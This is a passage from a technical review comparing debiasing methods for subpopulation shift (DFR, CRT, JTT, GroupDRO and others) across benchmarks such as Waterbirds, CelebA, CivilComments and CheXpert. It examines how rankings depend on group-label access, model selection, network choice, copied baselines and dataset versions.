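The main results are for the hardest setting, in which neither the training nor the validation data have group labels. Methods that normally work on groups work on classes instead. GroupDRO, for example, shifts weight between classes, and LISA's scores are identical to mixup's. Three methods cannot run without group labels, which leaves 17.

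Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its dominant type of shift. The methods often beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but rarely under attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. To find which part of the network produced the gains, the team split it into a feature extractor and a final classifier and trained each part either normally or on balanced data. The table shows how many points WGA changed, relative to ERM, when one part was trained on balanced data.

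| Part trained with balancing | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The gains in the bottom row support the idea behind last-layer retraining, that ERM often learns adequate features but weights them badly in its last layer. The zero under attribute imbalance suggests a limit to that idea, since the only gain there came from changing the features. Neither kind of balancing helped with attribute generalization. Each figure averages only a few datasets, so one dataset can change it a lot.

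### How one dataset decides the average

The next table shows WGA without group labels for seven of the 17 methods. CRT (classifier retraining) trains a network by ERM, then refits the final layer on training data, sampling the classes equally. ReWeightCRT uses class weights instead of equal sampling. The last column gives the best of all 17 methods, and the bottom two rows are calculated from the published scores.

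| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | ReWeight | JTT | DFR | CRT | ReWeightCRT | Best of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | DFR |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 | ReSample (74.1) |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 65.8 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 64.7 | SqrtReWeight (68.6) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 65.2 | Mixup, LISA, ReSample |
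| MetaShift | 82.1 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 | ReWeightCRT |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 | CRT |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | DFR |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | Focal (68.7) |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | ReWeight, CBLoss, LfF |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 50.1 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 53.1 | CRT |
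| CheXpert | 41.7 | 37.4 | 73.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 75.1 | DFR |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 31.1 | 33.1 | ReWeightCRT |
| Mean | 59.9 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.4 | DFR |
| Mean without Waterbirds | 59.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.5 | CRT |
| Mean rank among 17 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | CRT |

(ReSample draws rare classes more often. SqrtReWeight and CBLoss are variants of class reweighting, and Focal reduces the loss on examples that the model already classifies well.)

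No method is best everywhere. Eleven of the 17 have the top score on at least one dataset, counting ties, and none has it on more than three. DFR has the highest mean, a tenth of a point or two ahead of CRT. That lead depends on Waterbirds, where DFR scores 89.0% and the next-best methods score 77.5%. Without Waterbirds, the means of the top three are

$$\text{DFR: } \frac{794.9 - 89.0}{11} = 64.2, \qquad \text{CRT: } \frac{792.7 - 76.3}{11} = 65.1, \qquad \text{ReWeightCRT: } \frac{785.4 - 76.3}{11} = 64.5$$

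and DFR falls to third. CRT also takes first place if CelebA or NICO++ is the dataset left out. Leaving out any of the other nine keeps DFR in front.

CRT beats DFR on eight of the 12 datasets. Mean accuracy doesn't reflect this because DFR wins by larger margins, including 12.7 points on Waterbirds. Averaging each method's rank instead of its accuracy puts CRT first and DFR seventh.

DFR's large lead on Waterbirds probably comes largely from how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset. Without group labels, DFR can balance only the classes in its held-out data. But the Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so balancing the classes balances all four groups. CRT, by contrast, refits on the training set, where 95% of the birds match their background.

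DFR ranks first on NICO++ without group labels, but Bell and colleagues found it second worst there. Their ranking most likely came from SubpopBench's results with group labels. When Yang and colleagues gave the methods group labels, DFR scored 20.0% on NICO++ and ERM scored 25.0%. The extra labels may have hurt DFR because balancing 360 groups, some of them tiny, leaves much less held-out data than balancing 60 classes. DFR's lead without labels is uncertain, because it is only three points ahead of ERM and both methods have a standard deviation of about four.

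No method wins on every benchmark, even with group labels. Yang and colleagues also report best-case results, for which they allowed every method to use group labels and chose settings on the test set. In these results, DFR leads on Waterbirds (91.0%) and CelebA (90.4%), but LISA leads on CivilComments (73.7%).

Whether debiasing appears to help depends on the dataset. Without group labels, all 16 alternatives to ERM beat it on Waterbirds, but only three do on MultiNLI, two on NICO++ and one on MIMIC-CXR, where the margin is a tenth of a point.

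### Mixup, ReWeight and JTT from dataset to dataset

Mixup has almost the same mean as ERM, but its scores on individual datasets are quite different from ERM's. It gains 8.4 points on Waterbirds, 2.6 on CivilComments and only 0.4 on MultiNLI, where it ties for first. It loses 5.0 points on NICO++, 4.3 on CheXpert and 3.1 on MetaShift. The loss on CheXpert is unsurprising because mixup does nothing about rare classes. The gain on Waterbirds may come from less overfitting, since mixup does not weaken the link between bird and background.

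ReWeight, which here weights classes, tends to do best where one class is rare. It gains 32.0 points on CheXpert, 12.0 on CelebA and 11.3 on CXRMultisite, and ties for first on MIMICNotes. In all four datasets, the smaller class makes up 15% or less of the data. On NICO++, which has 60 classes of similar size, ReWeight comes last with 25.0%, ten points below ERM. The pattern fails on CivilComments, where ReWeight loses 3.9 points even though toxic comments are the minority.

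JTT gains 18.7 points on CheXpert and 7.8 on CXRMultisite, but it comes last on CelebA, at 48.3%, and is 12.2 points below ERM on CivilComments. Without group labels, researchers can't choose how long to train the first-stage model by checking that its mistakes fall mostly in minority groups.

These scores also depend on the network. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with other architectures and starting weights, again without group labels. On CivilComments with BERT, JTT scored highest (69.6%), followed by ERM (65.6%) and DFR (62.4%). With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, DFR scored highest (61.8%), followed by JTT (55.1%) and ERM (51.8%). JTT's 69.6% is also 18.6 points above its CivilComments score in the same study's main results, even though both used BERT. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

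Better pretraining can provide some of the same gains as debiasing. With the usual ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, DFR led ERM on Waterbirds by 22.6 points. With a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, ERM rose from 67.0% to 82.7% while DFR slipped from 89.6% to 88.6%, so the lead shrank to 5.9 points. On NICO++, ERM, JTT and DFR all scored 50.0% with the same transformer. Yang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data had by far the biggest effect of the factors they varied in this part of the study.

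### Does anything reliably beat ordinary training?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness ask a similar question about demographic groups. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared 11 algorithms, including ERM, on ten medical imaging datasets that range from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They trained over 7,000 models, with three seeds per experiment. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They looked at the worst group's AUC, the gap in AUC between groups and the overall AUC.

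Zong and colleagues ranked the algorithms separately for each pairing of dataset and attribute (age, sex, race or skin type), then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or a different one. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and uses no group labels, ranked best for worst-group and overall AUC.

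"Not significantly better" is a weaker finding than "no better", especially with ten datasets, several of them very small. MEDFAIR also provides less evidence about spurious correlations than its size suggests, because it lists them as a source of bias in only three of the ten datasets. It lists unequal group sizes and unequal class sizes in eight datasets each.

In a large comparison on tabular data, tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, matched or beat methods designed for robustness or fairness. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight datasets about income, health, credit, crime and education, using more than 340,000 trained configurations. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree ensemble XGBoost had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than neural networks trained with GroupDRO or a related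 method. A specialized method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither lead was significant.

The trees also took less compute to train. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 configurations of a robust neural network took 58 GPU-days. Trying almost four times as many configurations gave the trees more chances to find a lucky setting, but their scores also varied less across settings, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason they did well. Gardner and colleagues could not say whether the trees themselves or the way they are trained made the difference. The robust losses need a model that gradient descent can train, so the team could not simply apply them to trees.

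Both studies group examples by attributes, such as older women or younger men, and ignore the label. Such a group mixes examples that follow a spurious link with examples that break it, so its accuracy can be high even when the model fails on the examples that break the link. In the tabular study, overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87. On Waterbirds, however, ERM's average accuracy is far above its worst-group accuracy, so the good results for trees may not hold on data with a strong spurious correlation.

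Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with ERM on NH-Fair, a fairness benchmark that also includes a spurious-correlation dataset. Six of its seven image datasets have demographic attributes, and the seventh is Waterbirds. They tuned the optimizer, learning rate and other settings separately for each method and dataset, used over 10,000 GPU-hours and averaged results over five runs. Most of the methods did not clearly beat a well-tuned ERM, and none was consistently best.

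Gains on Waterbirds can be misleading. DFR raised the accuracy of the worse-off group there from 84.2% to 89.1%, but lowered it from 66.3% to 62.5% on FairFace, a dataset of faces. (These groups again ignore the label, so the Waterbirds figures are not comparable with the usual WGA.) Ten of the 13 methods beat ERM on the worst group on Waterbirds, but only two did on CelebA, where the task was to recognize wavy hair. Tan and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations are easier to fix than demographic disparities. Their own results don't fully fit that explanation, since 12 of the 13 methods beat ERM's worst-group AUC on Fitz17k, a set of skin images, by up to 2.1 points.

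The most dependable method was RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts to the training images and was not designed to reduce bias. Tan and colleagues counted how often each method improved on ERM for both groups. RandAugment did so on all seven datasets in both validation and testing. DFR did so on all seven in validation but only two in testing. A plausible cause is that it overfit the held-out data used to train its final layer.

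Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on five of the tasks without training them on those tasks. Qwen2.5-VL 72B reached 91.3% for the worse-off group on Waterbirds, higher than any of the trained methods. On CelebA it reached only 66.0%, against 83.8% for ERM. Bigger models were more accurate on average but did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results again depend on the dataset.

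### Changes of order in newer comparisons

*VB-MITIGATOR* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 debiasing methods with five seeds each. Its suite includes UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The dataset has two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object, and each matches the type of car 95% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for six of the methods.

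| Method | Uses attribute labels in training | CelebA (more biased version) | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0 | 94.0 | 84.6 |
| DI | Yes | 84.9 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
| MAVias | No | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| JTT | No | 74.7 | 90.9 | 72.5 |
| Debian | No | 49.2 | 94.7 | 49.0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 48.9 | 66.4 | 20.0 |

Each dataset has a different winner. BAdd wins on CelebA. It supplies the network with features of the spurious attribute during training so that the network is less likely to learn them itself. MAVias, the winner on Waterbirds, uses large pretrained models to list what is in each image and discourages the classifier from relying on anything irrelevant to the class. DI, which trains a separate classifier for each attribute value on top of shared features, wins on UrbanCars but ranks eighth on Waterbirds. Debian, which trains a second network to capture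 the bias, ranks second on Waterbirds, eighth on UrbanCars and tenth on CelebA.

Sarridis and colleagues took method-specific settings from the original papers instead of tuning every method equally, which may have lowered GroupDRO's scores. JTT got a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 1, while GroupDRO apparently kept the default of 0.0001. GroupDRO depends on strong regularization, and Idrissi and colleagues got 87.1% from it on Waterbirds, more than 20 points above its score in this comparison. Its last place on UrbanCars may therefore reflect poor tuning as much as the second spurious attribute, the explanation Sarridis and colleagues prefer. The comparison also includes the team's own methods, BAdd and MAVias, and has no ERM baseline.

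Seven of the 12 methods score at least 93% on Waterbirds, but those seven range from 46.9% to 84.6% on UrbanCars. Methods that look equally good on a benchmark with one spurious attribute can perform very differently when there are two.

The order can also reverse between two text tasks. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose simple patterns that a classifier might exploit, such as a negation word in the second sentence. They wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that were linked to a label and changed the classifier's predictions when removed, then used these to define groups for several debiasing methods. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, with three seeds each.

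For language inference, the models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue. The best method was a product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label. It combines the main model with a small model that is given only the spurious patterns, so that the main model learns mainly what those patterns cannot explain. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. DFR was no better than ERM.

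On CivilComments, DFR came first with both models. With BERT, it reached a WGA of 71.8%, against 59.0% for ERM. The winner on HANS came last of the six debiasing methods, at 64.7%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that DFR struggles on language inference because changing only the final layer cannot correct for patterns of sentence structure spread over three classes, but they did not test this directly. Part of the reversal could also come from the measure rather than the data, since HANS is scored by accuracy on a separate test set and CivilComments by WGA.

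Even on CivilComments, the ranking of methods depends on how the groups are defined. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced their patterns with a list of the words most strongly linked to a label, an ordinary product of experts improved from 66.0% to 69.3%. DFR fell from 71.8% to about 65%, which put the product of experts ahead on average, though DFR's results varied widely between seeds.

### Losers, successful families and causes

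Comparisons on this scale are useful for finding methods that rarely help. In SubpopBench, LfF has the lowest mean (52.9%), scores below ERM on nine of the 12 datasets and comes last on four. But it ties for first on MIMICNotes, and it reaches 94.4% on Waterbirds in VB-Mitigator, against 75.0% in SubpopBench. A poor average is therefore a reason to distrust a method's default settings, but it doesn't prove that the method can never work. SoftCon, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar features, comes closer to losing consistently. It is last or second to last on all three datasets for which Sarridis and colleagues report WGA, and it fails to converge on a fourth.

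The comparisons also show which families of methods do well. DFR, CRT and ReWeightCRT, which all refit the classifier after training the features, are the top three methods by SubpopBench's mean. CRT looks like the safest choice when there are no group labels, because it beats ERM on nine datasets and trails it by at most 1.7 points on the other three. However, it fails the "never significantly worse" test, because DFR beats it by 12.7 points on Waterbirds and neither method's standard deviation there exceeds one point.

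Explaining a ranking is harder, because real datasets differ in many ways at once. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come close to a controlled comparison because Yang and colleagues used the same task, attributes, processing and network for both. DFR improves on ERM by 34.1 points on CheXpert, but the best of 16 alternatives to ERM improves on it by only 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR. Class balance could explain this gap. It is the obvious difference between the datasets, at about 90 to 10 in CheXpert and 60 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR, and every class-balancing method does well on CheXpert. But the datasets also come from different hospitals, with different patients and possibly different rates of label error, which SubpopBench does not examine. Isolating the effect of class balance would require changing it alone within one dataset.

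## The same benchmark under different rules

The ranking of methods can change even on the same dataset, because researchers also choose which annotations a method may see, how to pick the final model, what to measure and where to get the baseline figures. Any of these choices can move a score by ten points or more.

### Access to group labels

Yang and colleagues ran SubpopBench with three levels of access to group labels:

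- **None:** methods worked on classes instead of groups, and the team picked models by worst-class accuracy on validation data.
- **Validation labels:** methods still worked on classes, but the team picked models by validation WGA.
- **All labels:** this is the best case described earlier, in which methods could work on groups and the team picked models by test-set WGA.

The table gives WGA for eight of the methods.

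| Method | CelebA, none | CelebA, validation | CelebA, all | NICO++, none | NICO++, validation | NICO++, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 |
| JTT | 48.3 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| GroupDRO | 68.3 | 78.5 | 89.0 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| LISA | 57.8 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 42.7 |
| ReSample | 74.1 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
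| ReWeight | 69.6 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 41.9 |
| CRT | 69.6 | 70.4 | 87.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| DFR | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 23.7 |

On NICO++, DFR comes first of 17 methods without labels, second with validation labels and 18th of 19 with all labels. Bell and colleagues took their figures from the all-label tables, which is why they found DFR second worst on this dataset. (The 20.0% given earlier for DFR with labels comes from separate runs in SubpopBench's comparison of networks.)

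Balancing 360 groups probably left DFR with too little held-out data. Yang and colleagues aimed for 25 validation images in each group, or 9,000 in all, but the validation set has only 8,726, so some groups fall short. If the smallest group had five images, DFR would keep five from each, or 1,800 in all, to fit a classifier for 60 classes. Its average accuracy also fell, from 82.5% with validation labels to 75.6% with all labels, as one would expect if it had too little data.

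If the attribute is unknown, group methods have to treat every example as having the same attribute value. 𝒴 × 𝒜 then contains one group per class, so the methods operate on classes instead. On Waterbirds, class reweighting gives every waterbird a weight of 4.3, whatever the background, so the link between bird and background remains.

LISA loses even more, because without attribute values to compare it can only blend random pairs, as mixup does. Its 57.8% on CelebA therefore measures mixup and isn't evidence against LISA, which reaches 86.5% with labels. Across all 12 datasets, with access to every label, ReWeight rises to the top of SubpopBench's published means and DFR falls from first to eighth.

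Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, note that researchers often call JTT and AFR group-agnostic, although both rely on group labels for tuning and early stopping. When the team chose settings without those labels, both methods performed well below ERM on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome.

Gourabathina and colleagues also consider the case where researchers know only some of the groups. They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if GroupDRO's objective omits it, either ERM is already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups or GroupDRO can produce a model that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. Omitting a group is not always harmful, but a high WGA over the known groups does not guarantee high accuracy on the others.

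### How to pick the final model

In SubpopBench, the methods train the same way with no labels as with validation labels, so the two sets of results differ only in model selection. On CelebA, the better selection rule adds 12.6 points to DFR, 0.8 to CRT and nothing to ERM. ReSample scores 0.4 points higher than DFR under one rule and 4.1 points lower under the other.

The effect is just as large on CivilComments, where class reweighting (ReWeight) rises from 59.3% to 69.9%, or from 13th place to second of 17. ERM stays at 63.2%, so class reweighting scores either 3.9 points below it or 6.7 points above it, depending on how the researchers select the model. Model selection seems to explain why class reweighting lost to ERM in the label-free results, which had looked like an exception to the rule that it helps when one class is rare.

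Yang and colleagues also directly compared selection rules that don't use group labels. They tracked validation measures throughout training, used each rule to choose a stopping point, and compared the test WGA there with that of the best possible stopping point. The table shows the average shortfall for each rule, in points of WGA.

| Rule: stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Waterbirds | Mean of six datasets | Mean of all 12 |
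|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

(The six datasets are CelebA, CheXpert, MetaShift, CivilComments, MIMIC-CXR and MIMICNotes.)

Overall accuracy does worst on CheXpert because about 90% of the patients belong to one class, and a model can score well by predicting that class most of the time. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the choice of rule hardly matters.

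Worst-class accuracy works when the worst group makes up a good part of its class. On Waterbirds, half the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, so failures on that group clearly lower the class's accuracy. In CelebA's training data, men are only 5.7% of the blond class. If the validation set is similar, a model can fail on most blond men with little effect on the class's accuracy, which may be why the rule loses five points on CelebA.

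A poor rule can change the ranking because it hurts some methods more than others. For overall accuracy on CheXpert, the drop in performance has a standard deviation of 24.9 points across models.

Even a less drastic change can produce new winners. Bell and colleagues reran the SubpopBench methods with all group labels but picked models by WGA on validation data instead of test data. On the eight datasets both teams tested, the winner stayed the same only on CelebA (DFR) and MultiNLI (GroupDRO). LISA replaced DFR as the winner on Waterbirds. Focal won on NICO++, although it had tied for 15th of 19 in the original all-label results. Random variation between runs probably explains some of these changes, since many margins are small.

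### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Precision measures how often a model is right when it predicts a given class, which WGA does not measure directly. The precision of a class is TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of examples the model correctly assigns to the class and FP is the number it wrongly assigns to it. Yang and colleagues find that the lowest precision over all classes tends to fall as WGA rises.

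An invented test set of 1,000 portraits shows why. It contains 80 blond women, 20 blond men and 900 people who are not blond. Models A and B are identical except that B labels a person blond on weaker evidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women correct, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Blond men correct, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Non-blond people wrongly labeled blond, of 900 | 20 | 90 |
| WGA | 40% | 80% |
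| Precision for blond | 80/100 = 80% | 92/182 = 51% |
| Average accuracy | 96.0% | 90.2% |

(The WGA figures assume that the false alarms fall evenly on men and women.)

Model B doubles WGA by finding 12 more blond people, at the price of 70 more false alarms. The false alarms barely affect WGA because they are spread over a large class. They have a much greater effect on precision. If a class makes up a share π of the data, and the model finds a fraction r of it but also assigns a fraction f of everyone else to it, then

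$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When π is small, even a slight increase in f can outweigh a large gain in r.

SubpopBench's all-label results on CelebA follow this pattern. DFR has the highest WGA, 90.4% against 62.6% for ERM, but its worst-class precision is 63.2% against ERM's 76.4%. MMD, which trains a network to give different groups similar features, has the lowest WGA of 19 methods (24.4%) but the highest worst-class precision (90.1%). However, it rarely labels anyone blond, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs to find the rare class.

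The trade-off between WGA and precision depends on why the model makes errors. On Waterbirds, DFR raises both WGA, from 69.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest precision, from 60.7% to 77.5%, because a model that stops relying on the background finds more waterbirds on land and mistakes fewer landbirds on water for waterbirds. On CheXpert, ReWeight raises WGA from 50.2% to 75.7%, but the lowest precision drops from 37.6% to 28.2%. This looks more like a model that merely favors the rare class, which finds more rare cases but also mislabels more common ones as rare. In a clinic, that would mean many more wrong predictions of the rarer result.

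SubpopBench's summary tables also mix measures, and their figures for three datasets do not match the WGA in the detailed tables. With all labels, the summary lists ERM at 83.1% on MIMICNotes, 50.1% on CXRMultisite and 28.2% on Living17, but its WGA in the detailed tables is 18.7%, 0.0% and 8.7%. The summary's Living17 figure is average accuracy. The label-free summary, the source of the means discussed earlier, has similar figures for these datasets and probably the same problem.

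The main conclusion holds without them. Over the other nine datasets, DFR still has the best label-free mean (69.7%, against 68.5% for CRT), and CRT still overtakes it if Waterbirds is also left out (67.5% to 67.3%).

### The choice of network

Yang and colleagues tested ERM, JTT and DFR with 11 combinations of image network and pretrained weights. Without group labels, DFR came first on Waterbirds with all 11 combinations, and the ranking on CheXpert was always DFR, JTT, ERM. The size of DFR's lead was much less stable. ERM's score on Waterbirds ranged from 26.5% to 82.7%, while DFR's ranged only from 77.4% to 90.0%.

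On NICO++, the order of the three methods changed with the combination of architecture and pretraining. DFR alone ranked first with one combination but came last with five. It scored 12.0% with a ResNet-50 pretrained using DINO, a label-free method, and 50.0% with the Instagram-pretrained transformer.

The choice of text model can also change the ranking. On CivilComments, DFR scored below ERM when both used BERT but 37.0 points above it when both used GPT-2, mainly because ERM then reached only 14.7%. A paper can therefore report a very large improvement if it starts from a network on which ERM does poorly.

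### Baselines copied between papers

Rerunning every rival method takes a lot of compute, so authors often copy scores from earlier papers. Those scores depend on the rules each earlier paper used. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) combine copied and new results in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*. Their method, DPE, replaces a network's last layer with 15 classifiers, each trained on a different balanced subset of the validation data. Each classifier assigns an image to the class whose learned reference point is nearest.

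The next table lists WGA for ERM and JTT from five papers. All five used a pretrained ResNet-50, so the network does not explain the differences.

| Source | Training and selection | ERM, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | JTT, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | Standard settings, little regularization | 60.0 | 41.1 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Tuned with validation group labels | 72.6 | 47.2 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
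| Idrissi and colleagues | Tuned with validation group labels | 85.5 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 random settings, no group labels | 69.1 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 48.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 random settings, validation group labels | 69.1 | 57.6 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| To and colleagues | ERM trained longer with more image augmentation; JTT copied | 77.9 | 66.5 | 86.7 | 81.1 |

ERM's scores on CelebA span almost 39 points, more than the gains reported for most debiasing methods. Whether JTT helps depends on the paper. On CelebA, it beats ERM by 33.9 points in Liu et al. but trails it by 4.1 in Idrissi et al. In SubpopBench, JTT trails ERM by 9.3 points without group labels and leads by 8.4 with validation labels, though that last result has a standard deviation of 11.9.

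Copying such figures into one table can reverse a ranking. SubpopBench tested CRT and JTT under the same rules, and on Waterbirds CRT scored 76.3% and JTT 71.0%. To and colleagues list that CRT score beside the 86.7% from JTT's original paper, which makes JTT look ten points better.

To and colleagues list DFR twice in the same table. SubpopBench's version scores 89.0% on Waterbirds and 63.8% on MultiNLI, while the version from the original work scores 92.9% and 74.7%. They separate the SubpopBench-style results from the others and test their own method, DPE, with two training recipes, which shows how much the recipe contributes. With SubpopBench's recipe, DPE leads SubpopBench's DFR by 2.0 points on Waterbirds. With the stronger recipe, DPE reaches 94.1%, which is 5.1 points above the same DFR score, but most of that lead comes from better ordinary training.

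The stronger recipe matters even more on CheXpert, where it raises ERM from 41.7% to 75.6%. DFR, the best of SubpopBench's 17 methods without group labels, scored 75.8%, so its lead over ERM shrinks from about 34 points to 0.2. However, the same recipe lowered ERM from 82.1% to 80.0% on MetaShift, so longer training and more augmentation do not help on every benchmark.

The practice continues in 2026. Gourabathina and colleagues compare their method with 24 baselines on seven datasets. In their comparison without group labels, they copy some results from the original papers and mark those they produced themselves with an asterisk. They also warn that one method in that comparison, GSR, used validation examples with group labels. These notes make the table easier to interpret, but they don't make the copied scores directly comparable with the new ones.

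### Different versions of one dataset

The coarse version of CivilComments merges the eight identities, which replaces their accuracies with a weighted average and hides the weakest. Suppose 100 toxic comments mention one identity and 300 mention another, and these are the hardest groups for two methods:

| | First identity (100) | Second identity (300) | WGA, separate | WGA, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
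| Method A | 50% | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Method B | 60% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |

Method B wins with separate identities and method A wins after the merger, although neither has changed a single prediction.

Published tables can mix results from the two versions. To and colleagues use SubpopBench's data splits, which have eight identities, and report 70.8% for DPE with group labels. Among the methods they compare with DPE, RWG scores highest, at 72.0%. That figure matches the result of Idrissi and colleagues on the coarse version, so the two scores probably come from different tests and don't show that RWG beats DPE.

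Waterbirds, by contrast, has label errors. The original version labels three landbird species (the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee) as waterbirds. If each is about as common as the average species in the source collection, they make up about 6% or 7% of the images labeled waterbird. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would then score only about 93% or 94% on images labeled as waterbirds on land, and a method would have to learn some of the wrong labels to score higher.

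Group weighting increases the influence of these errors. A meadowlark on land belongs in the largest group, whose examples get a weight of 1.4 under group reweighting, but its wrong label puts it in the smallest group, whose examples get a weight of 86. Correcting the labels could therefore affect some methods more than others, and differences of a point or two among methods that score about 94% may not reflect how well they ignore the background.

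## Controlled experiments that change one property of the data

Controlled experiments can help explain why the ranking of methods changes. Researchers build several versions of one dataset that differ in a single property, such as how balanced the groups are, and train the same methods on each version.

### Balance of the held-out data

Hill and colleagues used this approach to find out why last-layer retraining (LLR) works. They varied the group ratio (the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples in the same class) from 0.05 to 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size, and averaged each result over three seeds. For a fair comparison, they gave ERM the held-out examples as extra training data.

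On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, LLR clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. An LLR model refitted at a given ratio scored about as well as an ERM model trained at that ratio. Across ratios, the average correlation between the two methods' WGA was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a Swin transformer gave the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

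The standard datasets differ greatly in how balanced their validation data are. The next table gives the group ratio in each dataset's most uneven class, calculated from the group counts that Hill and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Ratio in training data | Ratio in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| MultiNLI | 0.02 | 0.02 |

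Waterbirds has the lowest training ratio in the experiment and the highest held-out ratio, which is the best case for LLR. When Hill and colleagues instead took the held-out set from the Waterbirds training data and did not balance the classes, LLR lost its advantage. It was then worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

SubpopBench's label-free scores allow a rough estimate of how much the split contributes to DFR's gain. On Waterbirds, DFR gained 19.9 points over ERM with the validation split, and CRT gained 7.2 with the training split. The difference, nearly two thirds of DFR's gain, may come from the split. On CelebA, where both splits are equally uneven, DFR leads CRT by only 4.1 points, and on CivilComments and MultiNLI it trails CRT. The estimate is rough because CRT, unlike DFR, reuses images that the network has already fitted.

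Hill and colleagues give a similar explanation for earlier reports that LLR improves WGA with class balancing alone. On Waterbirds, those experiments used half of the validation split. On CelebA and CivilComments, they started from networks trained with class-balanced upsampling, which had lowered WGA and left more room for improvement.

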